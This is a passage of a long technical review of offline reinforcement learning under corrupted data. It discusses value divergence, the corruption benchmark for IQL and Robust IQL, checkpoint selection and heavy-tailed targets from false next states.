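The second case requires the mean square of the next states' features to be less than 1/γ² times that of the features in the data, in every direction. At γ = 0.99, it can be only about 2 per cent larger. In the two-state example it is four times as large, so the condition holds only if γ is below 0.5.

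Wang and colleagues confirmed in a noiseless simulation that errors can grow even on clean data. They drew 100 features at random and set the rewards so that one set of weights was exactly right. The error still grew exponentially over 100 rounds, though more slowly with 200 transitions than with 100.

In the control tasks, every dataset contained a million transitions from the policy being evaluated. Uncorrupted transitions from a random policy were then added. The next table shows the root-mean-square error of least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which solves for the weights directly instead of updating them in rounds.

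| Task | Mean true value | No random data | 0.5 million added | 1 million added | 2 million added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

Adding more uncorrupted data made the estimates worse. The random records introduced states where the log contained little information about what the fixed policy would do, and the critic had to fit these states with the same weights it used for the others.

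LSTD has no rounds in which errors could grow, and its errors stayed moderate. Fitted Q-iteration sometimes did far worse. Wang and colleagues ran it on the original data mixed with a million transitions from one of four weaker policies. Its error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of the 24 combinations of task and policy. In 19 of the 24, the error was larger than the difference in value between the two policies, so the estimates couldn't reliably show which was better. These errors are also lower than they would be in practice, because Wang and colleagues chose the regularization strength that gave the smallest true error, which can't be done with only logged data.

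### Predicting when values explode

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, extended this analysis to neural networks, whose features change during training. They measured how strongly an update at one input changes the network's output at another. This quantity, the neural tangent kernel G(x, x′), is the inner product of the output's gradients at the two inputs.

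Consider a single transition, where x is the logged state and action and x* is the next state with the policy's preferred action. An update at x moves the target faster than the estimate if

γ · G(x*, x) > G(x, x)

In the two-state example, the two kernel values are 2 and 1, which again gives 2γ > 1. Yue and colleagues call this process self-excitation. For a full dataset, they collect the same differences in a matrix and compute its largest eigenvalue, which they call the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM). In their theory, the values diverge if SEEM is positive.

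They tested this on D4RL tasks with three-layer networks and a range of discount factors. A positive SEEM coincided with runs whose estimates eventually passed one million, the threshold they set for divergence. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until SEEM rose to a large positive value, then exploded.

The theory also predicts how fast the error grows. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, the inverse of the TD error should fall linearly and reach zero at a specific step. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run. The line reached zero at step 605, the same step at which the network's outputs and weights stopped being valid numbers. In the two-state example, growth is only exponential because the features stay fixed. In a network, larger weights also produce larger gradients, so growth is faster than exponential.

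Adam, the optimizer most people use, limits the size of each step, so the growth is slower. The size of the weights should then increase linearly with time, and the estimates should grow as time raised to the power of the number of layers. The three-layer networks followed the predicted cubic curve, on which doubling the time multiplies the estimates by about eight.

The forecast of step 605 was made only about 100 steps ahead, from growth that had already begun. The theory also assumes that the policy's preferred actions and the pattern of the kernel have settled. Yue and colleagues observed this settling in their runs but could not fully explain it. They also left out the slowly moving target network that most practical agents use. But SEEM requires no test episodes, so someone with only a log can compute it.

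Their analysis also explains why missing actions cause problems for a neural network. Far from its training data, the kind of network they studied is almost linear, so a small update near the data can cause a large change far away. In a two-dimensional example, an update at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the output at the updated point. When values diverged, the policy's preferred actions also drifted to the edge of the permitted range. The maximum therefore selects distant actions, and the shared weights make their values rise faster than those of the logged actions.

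### A rise and collapse on clean data

Yue and colleagues' main remedy is layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer of the critic to a standard mean and spread. An update at one input then has less effect on the values of inputs farther away. In a test on Walker2d data, layer normalization kept SEEM low and the values stable. Weight normalization helped less, while dropout and weight decay made little difference. With batch normalization, SEEM rose over time and the values oscillated.

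They also tried layer normalization on AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze for a rare reward. Their base method was Diffusion Q-learning (Diff-QL), which combines Q-learning with imitation of the data. In one large maze, Diff-QL with a weak imitation term reached a decent score before its values diverged and the score dropped to zero. With a strong imitation term, the score stayed at zero throughout because the demonstrations were too poor. With a weak term and layer normalization, the score stayed up.

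The next table compares the best score during training with the average of the last ten checkpoints.

| AntMaze dataset | Diff-QL, best | Diff-QL, end | With layer normalization, best | With layer normalization, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umaze | 96.0 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 94.3 |
| Umaze-diverse | 84.0 | 69.5 | 95.0 | 88.5 |
| Medium-play | 79.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 85.6 |
| Medium-diverse | 82.0 | 6.4 | 90.7 | 83.9 |
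| Large-play | 49.0 | 1.6 | 74.0 | 65.4 |
| Large-diverse | 61.7 | 4.4 | 75.7 | 67.1 |

Yue and colleagues took the best Diff-QL scores from the original paper and reran its code to get the final ones, so the two columns come from different runs. The best checkpoint of a noisy curve also always scores above the curve's average. However, the curves for the large maze show the same kind of fall within a run. A rise and collapse on corrupted data is therefore weak evidence that the corruption caused the collapse, unless the same agent stays stable on the clean version of the dataset.

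Removing records can have a similar effect. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1 per cent of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets, and values diverged in every algorithm they tested, including those that restrict the policy or deliberately lower their estimates. Total normalized scores across the nine tasks were only about 50 to 150. Layer normalization made little difference on the full datasets, but on the reduced ones it raised the total from 50 to 300 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions, and from 70 to 228 for a version of TD3 with an imitation term.

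They point out that in a complete log, the next state of one record is also the starting state of another, so training corrects that state's value directly. Random removal breaks this link, just as deleting the second record did in the two-state example.

Corrupting next states could break it too. When Yang and colleagues shift a next state, it no longer matches the state in the following record, so no record directly corrects the value that enters the target. This could affect even IQL, which never bootstraps from missing actions. Yue and colleagues used only true records, so their experiments can't confirm this.

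### Every transition present, and still unstable

Even a complete dataset doesn't guarantee steady progress. In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) gave a neural network every transition in small environments whose optimal values they knew. They varied only each transition's weight, to imitate the data an online agent would gather.

When they weighted the transitions by how often all past policies would have visited them, the value error rose sharply several times. The return fell at the same points, even when it had been close to optimal. When they used only the latest policy's visits, the value error fell quickly at first but then levelled off well above zero.

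They attribute both results to what they call a lack of corrective feedback, the problem in the seven-state tree described earlier. In one experiment, the value error tended for long stretches of training to increase most in the states that the policy visited most.

They also prove that in some environments with 2^H states, the number of rounds Q-learning needs grows at least in proportion to γ^(−H), even if the critic can represent the optimal values almost perfectly. This bound is exponential in H but grows slowly at typical discount factors. At γ = 0.99 and H = 100, γ^(−H) is only 2.7, so the unstable curves are better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

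Their algorithm, DisCor, estimates how much error has built up behind each target:

Δ_k(s, a) = |Q_k(s, a) − target| + γ · E[Δ_{k−1}(s′, a′)]

DisCor then weights each transition in proportion to exp(−γ · E[Δ(s′, a′)]/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weight falls as Δ grows. Transitions with unreliable targets get little weight until those targets improve. Robohub reports that adding DisCor to SAC raised the average success rate on six simulated robot manipulation tasks by about 50 per cent.

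Those agents collected their own data. On a fixed, corrupted log, DisCor could miss false records that the critic fits closely, because its error estimate, Δ, sums residuals computed from that same log.

### How long errors take to travel

Yang and colleagues' target network has a lag of about 200 updates, the same as in the combination-lock calculation. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, so an error should take about 100 × 200 = 20,000 updates to travel back across it, which is less than 1 per cent of the three million updates in a run. This is a rough estimate, not a published result.

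This assumes that the live network fits each new target almost immediately, which is optimistic. At 256 transitions per update, one pass over a million transitions takes about 3,900 updates. If each step back took a full pass, propagation would take about 400,000 updates, or 13 per cent of the run. The real figure is probably in between, because similar states share weights, so training on one state's records can also change the estimates for others like it.

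So if a score collapses after one or two million updates, the time errors take to travel along the chain is unlikely to explain the delay. Something else must change late in training. It could be the gradual fitting of false records described earlier, or feedback may set in late, for example because the policy drifts towards actions missing from the log or because the network changes until SEEM becomes positive.

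The size of the critic's estimates can help distinguish these causes. Fitting noisy rewards more closely leads to limited errors, such as the 67 points in the earlier example, whereas feedback can push estimates beyond anything the rewards could produce. No true value can exceed the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. For the parcel robot, with a top reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, any estimate above 100 must be wrong, and one that keeps climbing past 100 suggests feedback. This check needs no simulator, but it can detect feedback too late, because feedback may make the critic rank actions wrongly long before any estimate crosses the limit.

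## The 2023 corruption benchmark and its learning curves

The learning curves behind the backup explanation come from a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built to compare offline algorithms on corrupted data. It uses three simulated robots from D4RL: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. All three earn reward for moving forward. A Hopper or Walker2d episode ends if the robot falls, while a HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps.

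The main results use the "medium-replay" datasets, which hold the experience a SAC agent gathered while learning each task, so they contain many poor attempts as well as competent ones. Yang and colleagues corrupted 30 per cent of the transitions at the standard noise scale, one kind of entry at a time. Each kind of corruption had a random and an adversarial version, giving 24 settings across the tasks.

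### The algorithms

Behaviour cloning (BC) imitates the logged actions and learns no values. Three of the other methods are pessimistic, meaning they keep value estimates low for actions the data doesn't support. CQL adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the estimates of highly rated actions and raises those of logged ones. EDAC and MSG each train a group of critics and use a low estimate where their estimates differ.

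IQL trains three networks, each with its own loss. The critic Q learns by an ordinary Bellman backup, which minimizes the average of

(r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a))²

The network V learns from Q by minimizing the average of

w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

where the weight w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. This is expectile regression. With τ = 0.5, V is the plain average of Q over the logged actions, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q among them. Yang and colleagues used τ = 0.7. If the robot's log contains two actions equally often in some state, with Q-values of 5 and 6, V is 5.7.

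The policy then learns by weighted imitation, maximizing the average of

exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s)

With the benchmark's setting of β = 3, the policy imitates the better of those two actions about 20 times as strongly as the worse one. If all the Q-values in a state were equal, IQL would imitate the logged actions there just as BC does.

None of these losses uses the value of an action missing from the log, so IQL avoids the bootstrapping error that made SAC fail on expert data. A false reward or next state can still corrupt Q through the first loss. The second loss passes the error from Q to V, and V then carries it into the targets of earlier states. The policy does not affect either value network.

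### Scores at the end of training

The next table shows scores averaged over the three tasks and four kinds of corruption, and the percentage lost compared with clean data. RIQL is Robust IQL, the modified version of IQL that Yang and colleagues proposed.

| Method | Random corruption | Loss | Adversarial corruption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
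| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| RIQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

The percentages imply clean-data scores of roughly 24 for BC, 62 for IQL and 75 for EDAC. EDAC therefore fell from well above IQL on clean data to level with BC on corrupted data. CQL's two percentages imply quite different clean scores, so they are best treated as approximate.

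The averages hide large differences between kinds of corruption. These are the scores for Hopper with random corruption:

| False entry | BC | EDAC | CQL | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 1.0 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 62.4 |
| Action | 22.8 | 100.8 | 69.8 | 76.3 | 90.6 |
| Reward | 19.5 | 2.6 | 70.8 | 69.7 | 84.8 |
| Next state | 19.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 51.5 |

Corrupted actions did not visibly harm EDAC, but every other kind of corruption reduced its performance to almost nothing. IQL tolerated every kind except corrupted next states, which left its performance far below BC's.

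That last result depends on the task and the data. On HalfCheetah, IQL scored 36.7 with false next states, slightly above BC's 35.8. On a Hopper dataset that was half expert demonstrations, IQL scored 69.7 under the same corruption, while BC scored 52.4.

The smaller differences in the benchmark are less reliable, for two reasons. First, the scores are averages over only four seeds, so they are noisy, especially on Hopper. When Yang and colleagues doubled the size of the random noise in the states, IQL's Hopper score rose from 52.0 to 69.7, which is hard to explain except by chance. Second, they searched 24 combinations of settings for RIQL and list a separate choice for each task and kind of corruption, while IQL kept the same τ and β throughout. Tuning may explain some of RIQL's lead, but it can hardly explain the gap between 1.3 and 51.5.

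### What the curves led Yang and colleagues to postulate

Yang and colleagues published learning curves for all 24 settings. They describe RIQL's training as remarkably stable and note that the other methods can lose a lot of performance during training. They postulate that the Bellman backup causes these losses because it "can accumulate errors along the trajectory throughout the training process", particularly when the data is corrupted. They add that RIQL protects against this effect.

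The paper gives this explanation in two sentences of an appendix and does not test it by measuring value errors. The wording also doesn't distinguish error accumulation along the trajectory from error growth over training. Accumulation along the trajectory should lower a learning curve early in a run and can't easily explain a late collapse.

EDAC's final score was about 75 when trained on clean data but 23.5 when trained on corrupted data, so something about the corrupted data must have lowered it. The clean score is needed for this conclusion because some agents collapse even on clean data, as Diff-QL did in the AntMaze mazes.

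A different experiment in the same paper provides the most direct evidence for the postulate. Standard IQL trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. Yang and colleagues plotted the average Q-value for Hopper with false next states and found that it kept falling, reaching large negative values. A version with a single critic avoided this decline and scored higher. Hopper's rewards are mostly positive and this corruption does not change them, so large negative values must be errors. The steady decline is what one would expect if each backup lowered the targets for the next.

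So errors very probably did build up through the backup in this setting. But the average Q-value doesn't directly measure value error, and one task with one kind of corruption can't explain why EDAC failed with false rewards or false states. Yang and colleagues' theorem on IQL's robustness doesn't help either, because it assumes the value function is already correct.

RIQL's stable learning curves are also ambiguous evidence for the postulate. RIQL keeps IQL's one-step backup and discount factor, but changes how the critics fit their targets and how the algorithm combines their estimates. If the errors entering the backup are smaller, less error accumulates, so the stable curves are consistent with the postulate. They would be equally consistent with a critic that only fits false records less closely.

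### Behaviour cloning as a control

BC, the only method in the table that never performs a Bellman backup, lost only 0.4 per cent under random corruption. This is weaker evidence against the backup than it looks, because BC doesn't use rewards or next states, and half of its cells therefore amount to clean runs. Its scores under reward corruption and next-state corruption are identical to the last decimal place in every task, in both the random and the adversarial results.

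Corrupted states or actions can affect BC, but with random noise in either, it still averaged 23.6, compared with 23.8 in the unaffected cells. Random errors in an action tend to cancel when a network imitates many similar records, but adversarial changes don't. Adversarial changes to the actions cut BC's average from 23.8 to 11.6, and its HalfCheetah score from 35.8 to 14.0. A method without backups can therefore also be fragile if corruption affects the data it learns from.

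BC's scores also have little room to fall. Imitating everything a SAC agent did while learning gives a poor policy, so BC's Hopper score cannot fall by more than about 20 points. In the AntMaze tasks, where Yang and colleagues corrupted 20 per cent of the transitions, BC scored zero in every setting. BC doesn't train on rewards or next states, so corrupting them can't have caused the zeros in those settings.

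The comparison between BC and IQL is more informative for false next states. This corruption leaves intact the states and actions that both methods imitate, so neither policy is imitating false actions. The methods differ only in the weights that IQL computes from its value estimates. IQL scores 1.3 on Hopper and BC scores 19.5, so false values must have produced weights that are worse than no weights.

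The comparison with BC does not show how the values went wrong. A false next state corrupts the target for its own record, and that alone might reverse the ranking of some actions, even if the error does not spread to other records. A better control would use the corrupted entries without bootstrapping from them. For false rewards, it could keep IQL's weighted imitation but calculate the weights from the logged returns. Decision Transformer, a sequence model that also learns from logged returns, comes closer to such a control than BC does.

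### The same critic with a different policy

Yang and colleagues also asked which part of IQL makes it fairly robust. They corrupted the Hopper and Walker2d data, altering each of the four entries in a transition independently at a rate of 10 per cent, so about 34 per cent of transitions had at least one corrupted entry. They then compared standard IQL with three variants.

One variant set τ to 0.5, which made V a plain average. Another dropped V and used the critic's estimate for the policy's own action in the next state, while keeping a form of weighted imitation. Both did worse than standard IQL. The remaining variant learned Q and V as IQL does but trained the policy to maximize Q(s, π(s)) by gradient ascent. Its score dropped to nearly zero, well below BC.

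IQL's policy never influences its value networks, so this variant's critic was trained in the same way and on the same data as standard IQL's. Any errors the backup accumulated were therefore present in both. Only one of the two agents was useful, because their policies used the critic differently.

The reason is how far each policy can stray from the data. Suppose the robot's log contains motor commands between 0.2 and 0.6 in some state, and false records have made the critic's estimate rise steadily with the command. The version of IQL in the benchmark outputs a single action, and its loss pulls that action towards a weighted average of the logged ones. The false slope can shift the weights, but the average stays between 0.2 and 0.6. A policy that follows the slope will move to the maximum command, 1.0, where the log has no records to correct the critic.

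Following the critic's slope can work well when the data are clean. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared ways of extracting a policy from the same value function on clean data. One was weighted imitation of the kind IQL uses. Another followed the slope of Q, with an added term that rewards staying close to the logged actions. Following the slope did at least as well in 15 of 16 settings. With an IQL critic, it averaged 101 against 71 for weighted imitation on one cheetah task, and 52 against 53 on Hopper.

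Yang and colleagues' variant had no imitation term. It might also have failed on clean data by choosing actions missing from the log, but they report results only for corrupted data. Running this variant on clean data, and a version with an imitation term on corrupted data, would separate the effect of missing actions from that of false records. If the version with the imitation term still performed well, most of the damage would come from the missing actions rather than the false records.

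Either way, the experiment makes a falling curve weaker evidence that the critic is getting worse. A curve can fall while the value errors stay constant, if the policy gradually moves toward the states and actions where those errors are largest. In EDAC, MSG and CQL, the policy is also trained to choose actions with high estimated values, and those actions are used to compute the targets, so policy extraction and error accumulation can reinforce each other.

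### Why false rewards often do little harm

IQL handled false rewards well in all three locomotion tasks, even though they pass through the same backups as false next states. This suggests that accumulation isn't the whole explanation, since it should make both dangerous.

Part of the reason may be that offline agents can sometimes learn well without accurate rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including IQL and CQL. On several Hopper datasets, agents trained on the replacement rewards still learned to hop well, and some did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

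Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a bias in the data. A pessimistic agent avoids actions that lead outside the data, even when the rewards are uninformative. In Hopper, recording stops when the robot falls, so the agent must stay upright to remain within the data for long. Longer episodes in the data also tend to have higher returns. The agent therefore learns something close to the intended behaviour by staying within the data. They call this tendency a survival instinct and prove that it can produce near-optimal policies when the data has a strong enough bias of this kind.

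This explains only some of the results in the corruption benchmark. Li and colleagues found a weaker bias in the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, because many policies produced that data and an agent can stay within it in several ways, some of them poor. HalfCheetah has no such bias, since all its episodes have the same length, and agents trained on wrong rewards there did no better than imitation in most cases. Yet with 30 per cent of the rewards randomized, IQL scored 42.3 on HalfCheetah, well above BC's 35.8, so it must still have been learning from the rewards.

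A simpler explanation for HalfCheetah is averaging. When Yang and colleagues flip the sign of 30 per cent of the rewards, the average recorded reward for an action is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true one, so the ranking of actions doesn't change, as in the earlier example with noisy rewards. For IQL, this has the same effect as lowering β from 3 to 1.2, which moves the policy somewhat closer to plain imitation. IQL scored 42.6 in this setting, slightly more than with random rewards.

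Averaging works less well when true rewards are rare, as in AntMaze, because large random rewards can outweigh them. In one medium-sized maze, IQL scored 63.5 with corrupted actions but only 12.4 with corrupted rewards.

False next states are more dangerous for IQL partly because they produce occasional extreme targets, which don't average out so easily.

### Noise in the tests

A learning curve can also fall when neither the critic nor the policy has become worse on average. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, examined policies that several offline algorithms had learned from clean D4RL data. The worst episode in a ten-episode evaluation often scored far below the average. Scores also varied widely over the last ten evaluations of a run, so the result depended on when training stopped. Both problems were milder in an online agent trained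 with TD3.

Random action choices can't be the main cause, because one of the offline algorithms always takes the same action in the same state. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies generalize poorly to states missing from the data. A small deviation can take the robot into such a state, and whether it recovers may change from one checkpoint to the next.

Suppose a Hopper policy scores 90 in half of its episodes and 10 in the rest because it sometimes falls early. Its true average is 50, but the average of ten episodes has a standard deviation of about 13, and the average over four such runs has one of about 6. With this much noise, dips of 10 points would be common on a curve with hundreds of evaluations, but a lasting fall from 50 to nearly zero would not be.

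Averaging over seeds can also distort the shape of a collapse. If one run in four drops from 80 to zero, the average curve falls by only 20 points. If all four drop suddenly but at different times, the average declines in small steps and can look like slow error accumulation.

### Overfitting and sharp minima

Another possibility is that the network learns the averages first and memorizes individual false records later. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, but experiments on uncorrupted data show that training too long on few records can damage an offline agent.

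Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained CQL on simulated robot tasks with 50 to 10,000 recorded trajectories. With the smaller datasets, the average Q-value of the logged actions first rose and then fell, and the policy performed best near the peak. They then limited how much information the critic's internal representation could carry about the state. With 100 trajectories, this prevented the fall in Q-values, and performance no longer declined.

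The proposed mechanism is specific to CQL and doesn't involve memorized noise. CQL keeps lowering its estimates for highly rated actions that aren't in the data. With enough training, the logged actions become the highest rated, and the policy reverts to imitating them, both good and bad. This kind of decline should level off near the performance of the data, but IQL on Hopper ended far below it.

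Xu and Chen (2025) propose another cause in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They suggest that corrupted data leads training to sharp minima, which are settings of the weights where the loss is low but rises steeply nearby. A network at such a minimum may give very different values for slightly different inputs.

Their remedy, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), changes how the optimizer uses the gradient. At each update, it first moves the weights θ a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss L fastest:

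θ′ = θ + ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

SAM then computes the gradient at θ′ and uses it to update the original weights θ. This favours weights for which the loss stays low even after a small change in the worst direction. Xu and Chen applied SAM only to the network V.

They tested it on the same three tasks and medium-replay datasets, with 30 per cent corruption and three seeds. The tests covered corrupted states and a mixture of corrupted states, actions and rewards, but not corrupted next states.

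| Average score | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, random corruption | 34.47 | 44.40 |
| IQL, adversarial corruption | 22.45 | 36.03 |
| RIQL, random corruption | 33.97 | 39.47 |
| RIQL, adversarial corruption | 38.20 | 40.09 |

IQL improved in all 12 settings. Almost half of its average gain under adversarial corruption came from one Hopper setting, where the score rose from 16.33 to 55.34 with a standard deviation of nearly 28. RIQL improved in eight settings and got worse in four, including a fall from 60.40 to 49.81 on Hopper.

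The gains are evidence that the optimizer matters, but they don't show that sharp minima cause a collapse. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, applying SAM to the critic Q alone lowered the score, although Q is the network that fits the corrupted targets directly. Xu and Chen illustrate the smoothing with a plot of a reward surface, but their hypothesis concerns the loss surface. SAM could also help by making V smoother, so that smaller errors pass into the Q targets and less error accumulates through the backup.

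Xu and Chen's runs used the original benchmark's code and settings, so they also provide a partial check on its results. With random corruption of HalfCheetah's states, their scores for IQL and RIQL were similar to the benchmark's. But with adversarial corruption of Walker2d's states, RIQL scored 41.93, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 70.0. In the random settings that Xu and Chen tested, RIQL did no better than IQL on average.

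### Measurements to record beside the return

Most of these explanations imply different results for quantities that researchers can record during the same run. Recording the average Q-value over the logged transitions adds almost no overhead and can reveal feedback through the targets, as it did with IQL on Hopper. A growing gap between this average and the average Q-value of the policy's own actions suggests that the policy is moving towards actions the critic overrates.

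Residuals are more informative when researchers separate them by whether the record is corrupted. Since the researchers added the corruption themselves, they know which records are false and still have the original entries. They can compute the residual for each false record twice, once with the false entry and once with the true one. If the network starts to memorize false records, the residual with the false entry will fall while the residual with the true entry rises.

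Measuring the value error requires a simulator. At a given checkpoint, researchers can place the robot in a sample of states, take a chosen action, then follow the current policy and add up the discounted rewards. The value error is the difference between the critic's estimate and this Monte Carlo return. At γ = 0.99, 500 steps are enough for most purposes, because each later reward is weighted by less than 1 per cent.

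IQL's critic doesn't estimate the value of its final policy, so this difference can be nonzero even without any learning error. The change in the difference over training is more useful than its level, as is a comparison with an identical agent trained on the clean data.

| Possible cause of a falling curve | What the other measurements should show |
|---|---|
| Noise in the tests | Repeated tests of one checkpoint disagree; value error stays level |
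| Memorized false records | Residuals fall with false entries and rise with true ones |
| Accumulation along the trajectory | Value error grows with the number of steps still to come |
| Feedback between updates | Q-values and residuals keep growing |
| Policy extraction | Value error for logged actions stays level; the policy's own actions become more overrated |
| Sharp minima | Small changes to the weights cause large changes in value |

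Several causes can act together, so it helps to check whether the value error rises before or after the return falls. If it rises before, it could be causing the fall. If it rises only afterwards, the policy may have reached unfamiliar states for some other reason.

Changing the discount factor would test accumulation more directly. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the maximum accumulated error from 100 times the residual to 10 times when the errors have constant sign. If an agent collapsed just as badly at 0.9, accumulation over a long chain would be an unlikely explanation. The lower γ also makes the agent give less weight to distant rewards, so the comparison would again need runs on clean data.

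### Best and final checkpoints

Reporting only the final score can hide the instability, because readers can't tell whether an agent never learned or learned well and then collapsed. IQL's score of 1.3 on Hopper is consistent with either.

Reporting the best checkpoint hides the collapse and also inflates the score by chance. The Hopper policy that scores 90 or 10 with equal probability has a true average of 50. If a run kept that average throughout, the best of 100 evaluations would still be about 80. Algorithms with erratic scores gain more from this selection than steady ones.

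*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures a similar effect for choosing among separately trained policies. It reports an expected score of 63.8 for a single IQL policy on the clean Hopper medium-replay data. Testing two policies and keeping the better one raises this to 78.9, and keeping the best of three raises it to 85.2. The 21-point gain comes entirely from being able to test the policies in a simulator and choose among them.

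A fairer summary would give the best score, the average of the last ten evaluations and the learning curve for each seed. A large gap between the best and last scores would show that the result depends heavily on stopping training at the right time. Yue and colleagues compared Diff-QL's best and final scores in AntMaze and found collapses that were not visible in the best scores alone.

Someone with only logged data must choose a checkpoint without seeing the learning curve. For CQL, Kumar and colleagues recommend tracking the average Q-value of the logged actions and, if it rises and then falls, keeping the policy from around the peak. They also multiply the TD error by the horizon to estimate the possible value error, which corresponds to the case where all residuals share a sign. In one simulated task with a horizon of 30, TD errors of 1 to 2 implied value errors of 30 to 60, although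 no two policies could differ by more than 30. They concluded that the critic had not yet fitted its data well enough.

The checkpoint rule was tested on a real robot arm in a pick-and-place task. The dataset contained 200 trajectories, not deliberately corrupted, from a noisy scripted controller that succeeded 35 per cent of the time. The rule selected the checkpoint at epoch 50, which succeeded in 7 of 9 trials. The checkpoint at epoch 200 of the same run succeeded in only 2 of 9. This decline matches the fall in Q-values, although nine trials is a small sample.

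The rule could fail on corrupted data because it relies on CQL's estimates falling as the policy gets worse. If false records push the estimates up instead, the average Q-value can keep rising while the policy gets worse, and the rule would select one of the worst checkpoints.

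## Corrupted next states: heavy-tailed targets and the Robust IQL repair

As the benchmark's Hopper scores showed, IQL tolerates corrupted rewards far better than corrupted next states. Both kinds of corruption affect the critic only through the Q target, but they change the target in different ways.

### How a false next state changes the target

In the benchmark's random version, a false reward shifts the target by little more than 30 at most. A false next state s̃′ shifts the target by

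γ · (V(s̃′) − V(s′))

The data put no limit on this difference. IQL fits V only at states where some record starts, and a shifted next state is almost never one of these, so its value depends on how the network extrapolates. False next states therefore make IQL use the values of states missing from the log, even though it never uses the value of a missing action.

Some of these states could never occur, because the random corruption shifts each coordinate independently, while the coordinates of a real body depend on one another. Hopper's state includes the height of its torso and the angles of its joints, so independent shifts can put its foot below the floor.

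Noise in the recorded state can also bias the value, even if the noise averages to zero. Suppose the critic values the middle of a doorway at 10 and a point half a metre to either side at 6, because the parcel robot would hit the frame there. When the robot is in the middle, a faulty sensor records it half a metre to the left or right, equally often. These shifts average to zero, but the recorded next state is always worth 6 instead of 10. At γ = 0.9, the target is therefore always 3.6 too low, and more records from the same sensor don't reduce the error.

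For small, independent noise, the average shift in V is about

½ · Σ_i (second derivative of V along coordinate i) · (noise variance in coordinate i)

This bias is negative near a peak in V and positive near a trough. For a robot that has to balance, upright states probably lie near a peak, since leaning either way is worse. Noise would then lower the targets for the states a good policy visits. Yang and colleagues did not measure this bias, and their noise is so large that the formula can give only a rough idea of its direction. The adversarial version lowers the targets, because the attack searches for next states with low values.

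Such a bias also varies from state to state. It can lower the value of one action and raise that of another, whereas random rewards shrink values uniformly.

### Heavy tails

To see how corruption affects the targets, Yang and colleagues trained IQL for three million steps on clean data, data with corrupted rewards, and data with corrupted next states, then collected 2,048 samples from each. On Hopper, corrupted rewards barely changed the distribution of Q targets, but corrupted next states gave it heavy tails, meaning extreme targets were far more common than in a normal distribution with the same spread.

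They measured the tails by kurtosis:

average of (x − mean)⁴ / (average of (x − mean)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to outliers. If 98 of 100 deviations are ±1 and the other two are +10 and −10, the kurtosis is about 23. (The formula printed in the paper misplaces a square and would return the sample size, 2,048, for any data. The plotted values fit on a scale that ends at 6, so the calculation itself must have been different.)

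On both Hopper and Walker2d, false next states raised the kurtosis well above its level with clean data or false rewards. Higher kurtosis generally went with lower returns. On Walker2d, IQL scored 65.3 with false rewards and 17.7 with false next states.

This comparison covers only six combinations of task and dataset, all measured at the end of training. By then, IQL's values on Hopper had collapsed, so the heavy tails could be a result of the collapse as well as a cause. The measure also pools targets from all states, whereas a critic's fit depends on how the targets scatter around the correct one for each state and action. Adding HalfCheetah would help test whether heavy tails explain the failures. IQL coped with false next states there, so if they do, its targets on HalfCheetah should have lighter tails.

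Changing the loss gives stronger evidence than the correlation does. When Yang and colleagues replaced the critic's squared loss with the Huber loss, which limits the effect of outliers, IQL's returns with corrupted next states improved markedly on both tasks.

### Two critics and a falling minimum

IQL uses the lower of its two critic estimates both to fit V and to weight the actions that the policy imitates. This is clipped double Q-learning, which TD3 uses to counter overestimation.

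Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates also makes the policy imitate corrupted records less. The critics start from different random weights, and their estimates tend to differ more on corrupted records than on clean ones, so taking the lower one penalizes corrupted records. On Hopper and Walker2d, IQL with a single critic did notably worse than standard IQL under most kinds of corruption, though not with false next states.

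An example with invented numbers shows how the lower estimate can turn from a safeguard into a problem. Every step earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, so every state has a true value of 10, and V starts there. In each round, one critic lands above the shared target and the other the same distance below it. The example leaves out the upward bias of IQL's expectile regression, so V simply takes the lower estimate.

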